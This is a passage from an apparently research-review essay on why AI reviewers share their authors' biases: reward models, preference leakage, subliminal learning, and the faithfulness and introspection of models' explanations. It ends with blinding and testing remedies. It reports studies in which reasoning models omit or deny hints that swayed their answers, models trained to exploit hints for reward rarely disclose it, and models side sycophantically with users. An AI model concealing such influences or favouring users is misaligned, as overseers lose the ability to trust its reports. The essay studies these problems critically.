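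The result gives a reason to expect similar biases in two products built on the same pretrained model, even if different companies post-trained them. It doesn't show that overlapping training text gives models with different pretraining the same biases. OLMo and T5 had opposite biases on this test.

A reviewer can inherit its tastes in this way too. Developers build reward models to score other models' answers, usually by training an existing language model on pairs of answers, with a label for which one people preferred. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) describes two reward models that one developer had trained on the same preferences. When they scored one-word answers to the question of what the greatest thing ever is, the one built on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to versions of "Love", and the one built on Meta's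 Llama to versions of "Freedom".

Christian and colleagues found similar differences across ten leading reward models, and then trained their own from Gemma and Llama using identical data and settings. The gap narrowed early in training but remained after about 77,000 pairs of answers. Closing it seemed to take at least 100,000 pairs, and even then both models still differed from a third, Qwen. Since only the underlying model differed, this is strong evidence that a reviewer inherits some preferences from the model it was built on. But the questions had no right answer, so the experiment doesn't show that reviewers also inherit factual errors.

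### Answers that please the reviewer

Reward models also shape the author. Christian and colleagues set out the standard formula for this kind of post-training, in which the new probability of an answer is proportional to

original probability × e^(β × reward)

where β controls how strongly the reward counts. The odds of one answer over another are therefore multiplied by a factor that depends on how much higher the reward model scores it. Suppose a model gives a vague answer one time in three, so the odds are 1 to 2. If the reward model's preference for vague answers multiplies these odds by 4, they become 2 to 1, and the model is now vague two times in three. A reviewer trained on similar ratings will probably like the vague answers as well.

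Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, looked for such tastes by rewriting answers to make them longer, more flattering, vaguer, fuller of jargon, or more like a list. They tested 100 questions for each feature and had three people judge each pair of answers. People preferred the flattering version about half the time, while three language models from different companies (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) preferred it about 75–85% of the time. Switching between these models would therefore do little to protect a user from this bias.

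To trace the source of such preferences, Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 comparisons from the data used to train four reward models. When only one of the two answers contained a list, people had chosen it 65.5% of the time, and when only one contained jargon, they had chosen it 54.4% of the time. The reward models seem to have exaggerated these tendencies. On the rewritten answers, the features had an average correlation of 0.36 with a reward model's choices and −0.12 with people's.

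These figures alone don't prove that the training data caused the tastes. Bharadwaj and colleagues also trained a reward model further on examples that marked the rewritten versions as worse, which reduced its disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5%. So training data can change these tastes, though most of the disagreement remained. They could trace the data only for the reward models, so the flattery result for the three commercial models may have another cause.

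Post-training doesn't always change a model's writing and its judgment of writing together. Wataoka and colleagues had found that model judges favor predictable text. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) tested whether training that makes a model's writing more predictable also strengthens its preference for predictable writing. They followed two families of small models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, through post-training, and had the model from each stage write short stories and judge pairs of stories from the other family.

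After training, the models wrote clearly more predictable stories, but their preference for predictable stories when judging hardly changed. OLMo-2's stories became 7–9% less surprising per word fragment to a model from the other family, and Zephyr's became 24–25% less surprising. When the trained models were asked which of two stories was better, none showed an increase of even one percentage point in its preference for the more predictable one. The experiment used only ten story prompts, so it can't rule out an increase of about five points for the most different pairs. The trained judges did become more sensitive to a story's length and to which story came first.

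Models can also share a weakness because of gaps in their post-training data. Tsui, for example, argues that models overlook their own errors because that data contains few examples of corrections.

### Training on text that other models wrote

Developers often train a new model, the student, on answers from an existing one, the teacher. If the teacher or a closely related model later judges the student, it may favor answers that resemble its own. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested this by having GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.3 each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They trained a copy of Mistral-7B on each set of answers and had the teachers judge the students against each other, then repeated the experiment with Qwen-2.5-14B.

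The preference leakage score measures how much more each teacher favors its own student than the other teacher does. Suppose GPT-4o gives its student a 60% win rate, while Gemini gives that same student 40%. The average is 50%, and GPT-4o's figure is 10 points above it, or 20% of the average. The score is the average of this percentage and the same percentage calculated for Gemini's student.

With GPT-4o and Gemini as teachers and judges, the score was 23.6% for Mistral students and 27.9% for Qwen students. Using the Mistral students, Li and colleagues then varied how the judge was related to the model that wrote the training data.

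| Who wrote the student's training data | Preference leakage score |
|---|---|
| The judge | 23.6% |
| A student of the judge | 19.3% or 22.3%, depending on the prompts |
| A model from the judge's series, such as GPT-4o for GPT-4 Turbo | 8.9% |
| A model from another series by the same company, such as GPT-4o for GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.8% |

The judge's preferences were therefore almost as strong after two generations of training. The low score in the last row may have another cause, since the judges in that test were older models and probably made less consistent choices.

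The students differed only in who wrote their training data, so the data must have caused the judges to treat them differently. The judges probably didn't favor their own students' answers because they recognized them. When asked to identify those answers, they did about as well as chance, whereas a small program trained for the task identified which of three students had written an answer 82% of the time. Rewriting the answers to remove their style cut the score for GPT and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%, so style accounted for much of the judges' preference.

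The score detects a bias only when the two judges disagree, so it misses blind spots they share. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 had a score close to zero, which may mean that neither favored its own student. But the score would also be close to zero if both had the same taste and favored the same answers for the same bad reasons. Li and colleagues found the least leakage on questions with definite answers, such as mathematics, so the result applies more to taste than to factual errors.

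Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied social biases in *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks*. They use "bias inheritance" to mean the spread and growth of bias when developers train a model on text that a model wrote. They had Llama 3.1 8B write short biographies, mostly with prompts designed to introduce a bias, then trained the same model on a mix of these and real biographies. The model became better at identifying men's professions and worse at identifying women's. It also recommended higher salaries for both, but the increase was larger for men.

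In a further experiment, the prompts contained no deliberate bias, and the model wrote half of the text used in each round of training. Over several rounds, the gap in recommended salaries widened, and the model became less accurate for both men and women. But after similar training, GPT-4o-mini began recommending lower salaries for men and higher ones for women. The researchers suggest that its developer had already trained it to be fair to underrepresented groups. Training on model-written text can therefore change a model's biases, but the direction is hard to predict.

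### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Removing biased text before training may not be enough to prevent this. Cloud and colleagues showed in 2025 that a student model can acquire a teacher model's trait from data that seems unrelated to it, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure. Researchers instruct the teacher to love cats and have it continue lists of random numbers. They discard any reply that contains anything except numbers and train the student on the rest. The student starts as a copy of the same model but never sees the instruction about cats. When researchers later ask for its favorite animal, it often says cat.

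A model with only two weights, *u* and *v*, shows why it matters that the teacher and student start from the same weights. Suppose both weights start at 0, the model's answer to number questions is *u* + *v*, and its preference for cats is *v*. Raising *v* to 1 creates a teacher that prefers cats, but it also raises the teacher's answer to number questions to 1. The student starts with both weights at 0 and trains only to match that answer. Both weights affect the answer equally, so training raises each to 0.5. The student now has half the teacher's preference for cats, although its training data contained only numbers.

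A different model may use its weights differently, for example by answering number questions with *u* − *v*. Training then raises *u* to 0.5 and lowers *v* to −0.5. This student matches the teacher's numbers just as well, but its preference for cats is weaker than before.

*Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes the general case. Suppose the teacher differs from the shared starting weights by a distance ε in the direction Δ, and training moves the student by δ. The student's squared distance from the teacher then changes by

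|δ|² − 2ε(δ·Δ)

where δ·Δ is how far the student moved in the teacher's direction. If this is positive and the step is small enough, the second term outweighs the first, and the student ends up closer to the teacher. In the example, the change is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5. Cloud and colleagues showed that, under certain conditions, matching a teacher's outputs does move a student with the same starting weights in the teacher's direction.

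In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested how much the teacher and student need to have in common. They used small models, some of which started pretraining from the same random weights and some of which trained on the same text. The table shows how many students preferred the teacher's favorite animal more strongly than any student in a comparison group whose teacher had no favorite. The last column gives the median increase among those students.

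| What teacher and student shared | Students above the whole comparison group | Median increase among them |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia: same pretrained model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia: only the initial random weights | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Pythia: only the order of the text | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Pythia: neither | 19% | 0.8 points |
| OLMo: same pretrained model | 86% | 9.6 points |
| OLMo: only the initial random weights | 37% | 2.1 points |
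| OLMo: only the text | 48% | 3.4 points |
| OLMo: neither | 37% | 2.5 points |

The effect does not require a shared pretrained model, but it is much stronger with one. Starting from the same random weights helped in Pythia but not in OLMo. The advantage also depends on the training method. Students that shared the teacher's model had no consistent advantage when they learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word fragment instead of from finished lists of numbers.

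Related models may also respond to the same hidden signal. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) compared two OLMo-3 models and found that the internal change associated with a trait in one also made the other's number lists easier to predict. This did not happen with models from different families.

Subliminal learning can be fragile. In one test by Nief and colleagues, a Qwen model trained on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers about animals. Without the standard opening instruction used in training, the figure was 13%, not far above the 9% measured before training. They also argued that the effect came from LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of changing all of a model's weights. However, Tang and colleagues produced the effect without LoRA, as did Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) in *Regularization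 Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, who found that training all the weights takes far more data. With 25,800 lists, a student trained with the smallest LoRA setting chose cats 87% of the time, compared with 3% when all the weights could change.

Ordinary text can also pass traits between models. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) trained student models on paraphrases written by a teacher model with a preference for a particular animal. The students' preference for that animal rose by up to 19 percentage points, even when the paraphrased text expressed dislike of it. A reviewer who checked only the paraphrases' meaning would have had no reason to reject them. But most of this evidence concerns favorite animals, and it doesn't establish that false beliefs spread equally well.

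### One misconception from start to finish

An invented example shows how these causes can combine. Old window panes are uneven because of how the glass was made. Glass does not noticeably flow at room temperature, but many people believe that old windows are thicker at the bottom because the glass has slowly flowed downward. Suppose two-thirds of the web pages on the subject repeat this myth.

1. In pretraining, a model learns to repeat the myth in two-thirds of its answers, so the odds of a false answer are 2 to 1.
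2. In post-training, some of the people rating answers also believe the myth. The reward model learns to prefer it, which doubles the odds to 4 to 1. The model now gives the false explanation 80% of the time.
3. The same model reviews 1,000 of these answers in a fresh context. It approves 90% of the 800 false ones, because they match what it would have written, and only 50% of the 200 correct ones. That leaves 720 false answers and 100 correct ones.
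4. The developer trains the next model on the approved answers, 88% of which are false. If the new model reproduces what it reads, it will repeat the myth 88% of the time.

Each round of review and training multiplies the odds that an answer is false by the ratio of the reviewer's approval rate for false answers to its approval rate for correct ones. The table shows three rounds, assuming these approval rates stay the same.

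| Reviewer | Approves false answers | Approves correct answers | False at first | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believes the myth | 90% | 50% | 80% | 88% | 93% | 96% |
| Can't tell the difference | 70% | 70% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Knows the correct explanation | 20% | 90% | 80% | 47% | 16% | 4% |

A reviewer that treats the myth as true is therefore worse than no reviewer. In practice, developers also train on human writing and use other checks, which would slow or reverse the process. The experiments on pretraining, reward models and model-written text each support part of this sequence, but none followed a single factual error through all four steps.

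### Agreement without shared training

Some apparent shared errors come from mistakes in the test. Suppose two models answer 1,000 yes-or-no questions and each is wrong on 5% of them, independently of the other. The answer key is also wrong on 40 of the questions. Both models answer about 36 of those 40 correctly, but the key marks them wrong. They are both wrong on only about two of the other 960.

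Each model appears to be wrong on 8.6% of the questions. If these apparent errors were independent, both models should appear wrong on about 7 questions, but both appear wrong on about 38. This gives an error correlation of 0.40, close to the average Kohli measured, even though the models' real errors are independent.

The effect is largest for accurate models. If each model were wrong on 20% of the questions, the same 40 mistakes in the key would produce a correlation of only 0.08. Kim and colleagues and Goel and colleagues both reported that better models make more similar mistakes, and faulty answer keys could therefore explain some of that evidence.

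Some shared errors come from hard questions, as in Knight and Leveson's experiment, and correcting the answer key wouldn't remove them. Counting errors can't distinguish these errors from the ones that come from shared training.

Experiments that change the training avoid this problem, because the questions stay the same. But so far they have mostly measured tastes, social biases and cognitive biases. To test whether shared text causes shared factual errors, researchers could pretrain several models from the same initial weights, adding a false claim to the pretraining text of only some of them. They could then use the models as authors and reviewers, and check whether reviewers trained on the claim approved it more often. Some of the OLMo models that Tang and colleagues used could be a starting point, because they began with the same random weights but were trained on different text.

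## Can a model say what biased its judgment?

Researchers can trace a bias to its source by retraining a model, but people who use a finished model can't. They can ask the model to explain its answer, and reasoning models write out their working without being asked. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reports the factors that influenced the answer. A reader could learn from a faithful explanation that something irrelevant had decided the answer, even if the model did not identify a problem.

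In 2023, Turpin and colleagues found that a misleading cue in a question, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert, could sway models' answers. The models' step-by-step explanations did not mention the cue.

### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

Yanda Chen and colleagues ran a similar test on two reasoning models in 2025, as Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me*. They added six kinds of hints to multiple-choice questions and, whenever a hint changed a model's answer, checked whether its written reasoning acknowledged the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning acknowledged it 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's did 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer, so length doesn't indicate honesty. When models were trained further to exploit hints for reward, their reasoning mentioned this less than 2% of the time. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) adds that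 some reasoning models denied seeing hints they had used.

Young repeated the test on 12 open reasoning models, with 498 questions and the same six kinds of hint. The hints influenced 10,276 answers. ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash acknowledged the hint in 39.7% of its influenced answers, and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale did so in 89.9%. A model's family and training predicted its acknowledgment rate better than its size did. The rate also varied with the kind of hint, and was only 53.9% for hints that played on a model's tendency to agree with people.

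These disclosure rates determine how reassuring it is when an explanation doesn't mention a cue. Suppose a cue has swayed 20 of 100 answers, and the model never reports an influence that wasn't there. If the model discloses 25% of the real influences, 95 explanations don't mention the cue, and 15 of those answers (16%) were swayed. That is only slightly below the 20% rate for all answers, so the user has learned very little. If the model discloses 90%, only 2 of the 82 answers whose explanations don't mention the cue (2.4%) were swayed.

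Young also searched the text for keywords that acknowledged a hint, and found them in about 87.5% of the reasoning but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young concludes that models recognize the influence and then suppress it. But final answers are much shorter than the reasoning, so they may leave out the hint just for brevity. A keyword search also can't reliably distinguish mentioning a hint from admitting that the hint decided the answer. Even three more careful methods, applied to the same 10,276 cases, gave overall disclosure rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

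*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a model's reasoning can leave out a hint and still be faithful. An explanation can be incomplete without being false, and people's explanations are usually incomplete too. This distinction doesn't help an auditor much, though, because the auditor needs to know what was left out.

All of these tests use hints that are visible in the question, so a model could in principle identify the words that swayed it. It couldn't do that with a stereotype learned in training, because the question would contain no such hint.

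### The seventeen-year-old's answer

Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, tested models for a bias of this kind. Three community college students, a 17-year-old man, a 28-year-old woman and a 45-year-old man, had answered the extra-credit question "What is happiness? Are you happy?" by hand. The 17-year-old wrote formally and cautiously, calling happiness a concept with numerous interpretations. The 45-year-old wrote about wanting season tickets for hockey. Lee gave six models all three answers and asked them to match each to its writer and state their confidence.

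Lee ran 1,081 sessions, some with extra information or different instructions. After 603 of them, Lee revealed the right answers and asked the model to explain its choices. The accuracy and confidence figures below come from the sessions with no extra information, where guessing would give 33% accuracy. The last column covers all 603 explanations.

| Model | Texts matched correctly | Average stated confidence | Explanations that mention stereotyping |
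|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67% | 18 of 96 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 87% | 10 of 52 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 64% | 16 of 114 |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 73% | 5 of 113 |
| GPT-4o | 25% | 86% | 2 of 114 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88% | 68 of 114 |

DeepSeek V4 named stereotyping far more often than any other model, yet it had the lowest accuracy and the highest confidence. It attributed the 17-year-old's answer to one of the adults in 38 of 42 sessions.

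DeepSeek's count is high partly because it made more mistakes and so had more stereotyping to explain. But GPT-4o and Grok 4.5 made nearly as many mistakes and hardly ever mentioned stereotyping. The difference seems stylistic. DeepSeek also began 108 of its 114 explanations by thanking the user, which no other model did. It wrote these explanations after seeing the correct ages, and anyone who learns that a teenager wrote the formal answer can work out that formality was misleading. The explanations may well be right, but they don't show that the model had any access to how it had made the judgment. Lee also counted words that begin with "stereotyp" without checking in every case that the model was criticizing itself.

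Each session started afresh, so DeepSeek could not apply what it had said in an earlier one. In one set of sessions, Lee added a sentence beforehand telling the models that writers may adapt their style to their audience, which is the study's closest test of whether such an insight helps. The added sentence raised GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy from 63% to 84%. DeepSeek's went from 23% to 18%, a small change that could be due to chance.

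The study can't show how often models misjudge writers' ages. It used only three texts, which Lee chose because they don't fit the stereotype. If older people usually do write more formally, then guessing age from formality is reasonable, even though it failed on these texts. No people took the test, so human readers might have done just as badly.

### Predicting its own behavior

A model that explains its judgment poorly may still have information about itself that it didn't use. Researchers therefore look for privileged access, meaning information a model has about itself that an outsider with the same evidence lacks.

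In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict features of their own answers without giving the answers. For example, a model might predict the second letter of the word it would use to complete "Near the summits of Mount". If it would write "Fuji", the right prediction is "u". The researchers then trained a different model on the same number of examples of the first model's behavior and compared the two on new tasks.

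Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behavior correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's behavior correctly only 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o also predicted itself better than Llama predicted it, at 49.4% versus 36.6%, so greater general ability can't explain the result. More examples did not close the gap, as GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama leveled off at about 35%.

Binder and colleagues also changed GPT-4o's behavior by training it on another model's answers, with no questions about itself in the training. Where its behavior had changed, GPT-4o predicted the new behavior 35.4% of the time and the old behavior 21.7% of the time. Its predictions therefore did not come only from what it had learned about itself earlier.

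These results could still arise without introspection. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) notes that a model may predict itself better than another model can because the two differ in training or design. Testing in both directions doesn't rule this out, since every model resembles itself more than it resembles any other. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reports that frontier models have privileged access to themselves, using a benchmark meant to separate such access from what an outside observer could infer, but finds that it doesn't carry over easily between models or tasks.

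The result in *Looking Inward* most relevant to self-audit is that Llama was no better than GPT-4o at predicting one of Llama's own biases. Models often abandon an answer when a user asks "Are you sure?", and Binder and colleagues trained models to predict when this would happen. Llama predicted its own reversals with 74.5% accuracy and GPT-4o predicted Llama's with 76.5%, both well above the 50% expected from guessing.

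The researchers suspect that a model predicts its own behavior by working out its answer internally and then extracting the feature it was asked about. This would explain why the models failed to predict features of longer outputs, such as the tone of a movie review they would write. It would also limit what self-prediction can reveal about bias, because a model that simulates a biased judgment will predict the biased answer correctly without identifying its cause.

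### Reporting what influenced a choice

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, tested more directly whether models know what causes their choices, with a method like the one Morris and colleagues used on people choosing homes. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose on behalf of 100 imaginary people, such as Macbeth shopping for a condo. Each person cared about five features, and the researchers gave each feature a random weight. The models saw 50 sample choices per person but never the weights. The researchers then had the models make new choices, used these to estimate the weights the models were actually applying, and asked the models to report those weights.

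The reported and actual weights had a correlation of 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. Before the training, the correlations were near zero (0.10 and −0.01). Because the weights were random, the models couldn't have guessed them from common sense about what buyers want. They also couldn't have inferred them from choices they had just made, because they reported the weights in separate conversations.

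Training on examples of correct reports raised the correlations to 0.74 and 0.75, a little below the figures for people choosing homes. It also improved reports about choices for new imaginary people, where the models relied on preferences they already had. For GPT-4o, the correlation on these choices rose from 0.46 to 0.71. The evidence from these choices is weaker, because common sense could guide both the choices and the reports.

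Plunkett and colleagues leave open whether the models were introspecting. Training a model to weigh ceiling height heavily may also have trained it to report that it does, even if it never examines how it chooses. The questions also named every feature that mattered, as in the experiments with people, so the models never had to identify an influence that wasn't listed.

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) also studied the hints that models fail to mention. They gave a small model, Qwen3-8B, multiple-choice questions with and without a line such as "Hint: A" and recorded whether the hint changed its answer. It did in about half of the cases. But when they asked Qwen whether the hint made a difference, it answered yes only 8.6% of the time.

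They then trained two models, a copy of Qwen and Llama 3.1 8B, to predict the hint's effect on Qwen's answers. The Qwen copy correctly predicted both whether the answer would change and what it would be 83% of the time, compared with 58% for Llama. Since both had the same training examples, the examples alone can't account for Qwen's lead. So a model that almost never reports a hint's influence can learn to do so, at least for a simple hint in a known place.

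### Noticing a planted thought

If a model can observe its own processing, it should notice when someone interferes with that processing. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) tested this on Claude models at Anthropic. Lindsey recorded a model's internal activity in response to a request such as "Tell me about dust" and subtracted its average activity for similar requests about other words. This left a pattern of numbers that represented dust. Lindsey then added the pattern to the model's activity while asking the model whether it detected an injected thought.

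With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed the injection and named the concept about 20% of the time. Each control removes a simpler explanation:

- The model might say yes whatever happens. In 100 trials with no injection, it never did.
- The injection might make the model more inclined to say yes to anything. Lindsey injected the same patterns during unrelated questions whose answer was no, and yes answers did not increase.
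- The model might notice that it had started writing about dust and infer the rest. Lindsey counted only trials in which it reported the injection before mentioning the concept.
- The model might claim to detect a thought only as an excuse to talk about it. When the instructions let it talk about a concept of its choice either way, it still succeeded in 18% of trials.

Most attempts failed, however. When Lindsey asked whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the setup, 2 of 50 responses suggested that it had noticed the injection. Opus 4 and 4.1 did best among the models tested, so their successors might do better.

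Even a model that correctly reports a change in its own processing may have little self-knowledge. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) disturbed a model's processing of one sentence out of nine and asked the model which one they had altered. With the most favorable settings, OLMo 3 32B was right 89.6% of the time, against 11% for guessing. But early in training, when the model was still guessing, a simple classifier that read its internal numbers could find the altered sentence 98% of the time. Even before training, when the weights were random, the classifier was right 37% of the time. The disturbance evidently leaves an obvious trace, so a model need not have wide access to its own reasoning to report it.

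Unlike an injected thought, a bias learned in training is also part of the model's normal processing. A model that can detect the disturbance caused by an injection might therefore find nothing unusual about a biased judgment.

Some models seem to consult their earlier internal activity to decide whether an output was theirs. In one experiment, Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into Claude's reply, and Claude later called it an accident. When Lindsey also planted the idea of bread in the model's activity before the word appeared, Claude accepted the word as intended. A reviewer in a fresh context has no record of such earlier activity, so opening a new session to avoid self-attribution bias may also remove some of the information available to the model about how it reached its judgment.

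### Inside knowledge and shared blind spots

Because of their similarity, a reviewer built from the same model as the author may be better at describing how the author works, but it is also more likely to share the author's biases. Li and colleagues trained several models to describe which kinds of text activate particular patterns inside Llama 3.1 8B. Llama 3.1 8B scored 76 out of 100, its predecessor Llama 3 8B scored 77, and Qwen3-8B scored 70. The much larger Llama 3.1 70B scored no more than 74. A model can therefore learn to describe another model's internals, and it seems to do this better when the two are closely related.

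To catch a bias, a reviewer must identify what influenced the judgment and recognize that it should not have. In Lee's test, a second copy of DeepSeek might correctly report that formal wording had decided the answer, then approve the answer because it also treats formal wording as good evidence of age. A model without that stereotype would object if it identified formal wording as the reason.

Suppose the two steps are independent, and the chance of identifying the influence is the success rate in the hint experiment, 83% for the same model and 58% for another. If the other model recognizes 90% of the influences it identifies as improper, it catches 0.58 × 0.90, or 52%, of the biased judgments. The same model identifies more influences, but it must recognize at least 63% of those as improper to do as well. If it recognizes only 40%, it catches a third of the biased judgments.

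The advantage in the first step may also be smaller for some biases. Llama had no advantage in predicting its own reversals under questioning, perhaps because GPT-4o was the stronger model, or because predicting a reversal requires simulating two answers instead of one.

Garg (2026) ran a small test of the trade-off in *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?* Models trained to have different characters judged the same stories. A judge's character affected its scores, but judges only slightly favored stories by models with their own character or from their own family. Being from the same family also did not help a judge recognize the character of the model that wrote a story.

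In this experiment, similarity led to little favoritism and gave the judges no useful inside knowledge. But the experiment covers only stories, which have no correct score, so it can't show whether similar judges overlook the same errors. The judges also worked from finished stories and weren't asked to predict or explain the author's behavior, the tasks where the other experiments found an advantage.

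## Which checks supply what self-review lacks?

People who can't tell what biased a judgment may still judge well if someone withholds the biasing information beforehand or checks the result against something other than their opinion. The most popular remedies instead rely on people trying harder. Dror (2025), in *Biased and Biasing*, calls the belief that willpower can remove a bias an "illusion of control" and argues that trying to suppress a bias can strengthen it. In Charlton's experiment with the Mayfield story, four of five fingerprint experts changed their decisions although they were told to disregard the story.

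The evidence for training people to be aware of bias is only slightly better. *A Forensic Science-Based Model for Identifying and Mitigating Forensic Mental Health Expert* dismisses reflection and willpower but credits such training with some benefit, partly based on Pronin and Kugler's work. Their lesson on introspection changed people's estimates of their own bias, which doesn't mean it reduced their errors. Dror holds that awareness alone doesn't stop a bias, and that experience can make it worse by strengthening an expert's expectations. The critical thinking classes that Bishop and colleagues tested did reduce some biases, but they taught people to reason better rather than just warning them about bias.

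### Withholding information until after the judgment

Blinding means withholding information that a judge doesn't need. For example, a confession can't sway a fingerprint examiner who never hears of it. Yet according to Dror, examiners learn about the suspect's criminal history in more than 40% of cases.

An examiner does need to see the suspect's print, which can itself cause bias. Linear sequential unmasking deals with this by controlling the order in which the examiner sees things:

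1. A colleague removes information that has no bearing on the comparison, such as a confession.
2. The examiner studies the crime-scene print alone, marks its features and records how certain each one is.
3. Only then does the examiner see the suspect's print and compare the two.
4. The examiner may still revise the original marks, but has to record every change. Stricter versions allow changes only to features that the examiner had marked as uncertain.

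An expanded version, LSU-E, applies the same principle to other evidence by presenting the most objective and least suggestive information first. For example, Dror recommends that jurors hear a recording before reading its transcript, because reading the transcript influences what they hear.

In the Mayfield case, the FBI examiners charted five points of agreement that matched nothing on the finger that had left the print. If they had marked the features of the Madrid print before seeing Mayfield's, a supervisor could have seen which features they added or changed afterward. But Mayfield's fingerprint really did resemble that of the man who left the print, so the examiners might still have wrongly identified Mayfield.

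The evidence for this procedure is mostly indirect. Experiments with case hints and shuffled rankings show that the information it withholds can change judgments, but they don't measure how many errors a laboratory would avoid by withholding it. *A Forensic Science-Based Model* cites a review of 22 studies on bias in forensic psychology, fewer than a third of which dealt with ways to reduce bias.

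In blind verification, the second examiner doesn't know the first examiner's conclusion. In *Evaluating bias in forensic evidence*, Hefetz (2025) counts the lack of a fully independent blind check among the conditions that led to the Mayfield error.

The experiment by Ulery and colleagues shows roughly how much blind verification can help. Their examiners wrongly excluded 8.8% of true matches. If a second examiner catches 81% of those errors, about 1.7% of true matches remain wrongly excluded. If the same examiner rechecks blind, about 2.6% remain. Most of the benefit therefore comes from rechecking blind, and a smaller part from using a different examiner. Nobody measured how much of the benefit would be lost if the second examiner knew the first decision.

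A second examiner who doesn't know the first one's conclusion can still repeat the error if both have heard the same misleading story. A detective who tells both about a confession, for example, gives them the same reason to err. Dror calls the spread of bias from one part of an investigation to another a bias cascade. To prevent it, a laboratory has to withhold the story from both examiners.

### A copy that never learned the fact

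Getting a judge to ignore information is harder than withholding it. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) compared the two approaches in GPT-4.1 and the small model Qwen2.5-7B. They wrote 65 yes-or-no decisions about a person, such as whether to approve a loan, and varied the person's race and gender to make 520 versions. They also wrote a version of each decision that mentioned neither. A model's answer to that version shows what it would have decided without the information.

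The table shows how far, on average, the answers with race and gender were from the blind answers. The differences are in log-odds, the natural logarithm of P(yes)/P(no).

| Instruction to the model | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Don't discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Answer as if you didn't know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Answer only from a rewritten version without them | 3.81 | 7.25 |

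A shift of 1.34 multiplies or divides the odds by about 3.8, which can raise a model's chance of saying yes from 50% to 79%. Every instruction moved the answers further from the blind ones, and asking the models to imagine not knowing moved them furthest. In the last row, the models had the rewritten version in the same conversation as the original and still could not answer as if they had seen only the rewritten one.

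These figures sometimes exaggerate the practical effect. A model that moves from 99.8% to 99.99% sure of "yes" has shifted by about 3, but its decision is the same. The instructions also reduced some average differences between groups, though both models still favored Black people after the first three instructions. An average can improve while individual decisions get worse, because shifts in opposite directions cancel out. In one scholarship decision, GPT-4.1 normally favored male applicants, but when asked to answer as if it didn't know their gender, it favored female applicants by a wider margin.

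Christian and Mazor then gave the models a tool for sending a question to a copy of themselves in a fresh context. When the researchers supplied an answer from a copy that had seen only the question without race and gender, both models mostly adopted it. Their answers moved closer to those given without race and gender than under any instruction alone, and no significant bias for or against any group remained.

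The models were less reliable when they had to use the tool themselves. Even when told to ignore race and gender, they consulted a copy in only 24% to 30% of cases. GPT-4.1 left gendered pronouns in a third of the questions it sent the copy, and Qwen did so in 78%. A developer who knows which facts to remove would therefore do better to remove them with a separate program and use the blind copy's answer directly.

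The researchers also tested sycophancy, a model's tendency to side with the user. They wrote 60 disputes, such as one between roommates over cleaning, and switched which side the user was on. Both models favored the user on average. Telling GPT-4.1 not to be sycophantic made it favor the other side. Giving a model the answer from a copy that didn't know which side the user was on reduced the bias but didn't eliminate it. GPT-4.1 adopted the copy's answer 83% of the time when that answer favored the user and 76% of the time when it didn't.

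Christian and Mazor take this as evidence that the models were sometimes knowingly biased. But a model may find one side more convincing because it is labeled as the user's, without intending to please the user.

People can't consult a copy of themselves that never learned a fact. Research on hindsight bias shows that they also struggle to estimate what they would have thought without it, even when researchers tell them to try or pay them for accuracy. The closest substitutes are a colleague who hasn't heard the fact and notes they wrote before learning it, such as those produced by linear sequential unmasking.

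A blind copy removes only the influence of the fact withheld from it. It has the same weights, so it keeps every other bias. It may also still guess a person's race from a name or an address. Blinding would not have helped DeepSeek identify the 17-year-old's answer, because its mistake came from how it interpreted the writing.

### Tests and proof checkers

To find errors that the author and the reviewer share, a check has to depend on something other than their opinions. A software test, for example, runs a program on a chosen input and compares the output with the expected one. A patch that crashes fails the test even if the model that wrote it is confident.

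A test covers only the inputs that somebody chose. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, every program had passed 200 tests, yet the average program failed on about 700 of the next million. The probability that a program with that failure rate passes 200 randomly chosen tests is

(1 − 0.0007)^200 ≈ 0.87

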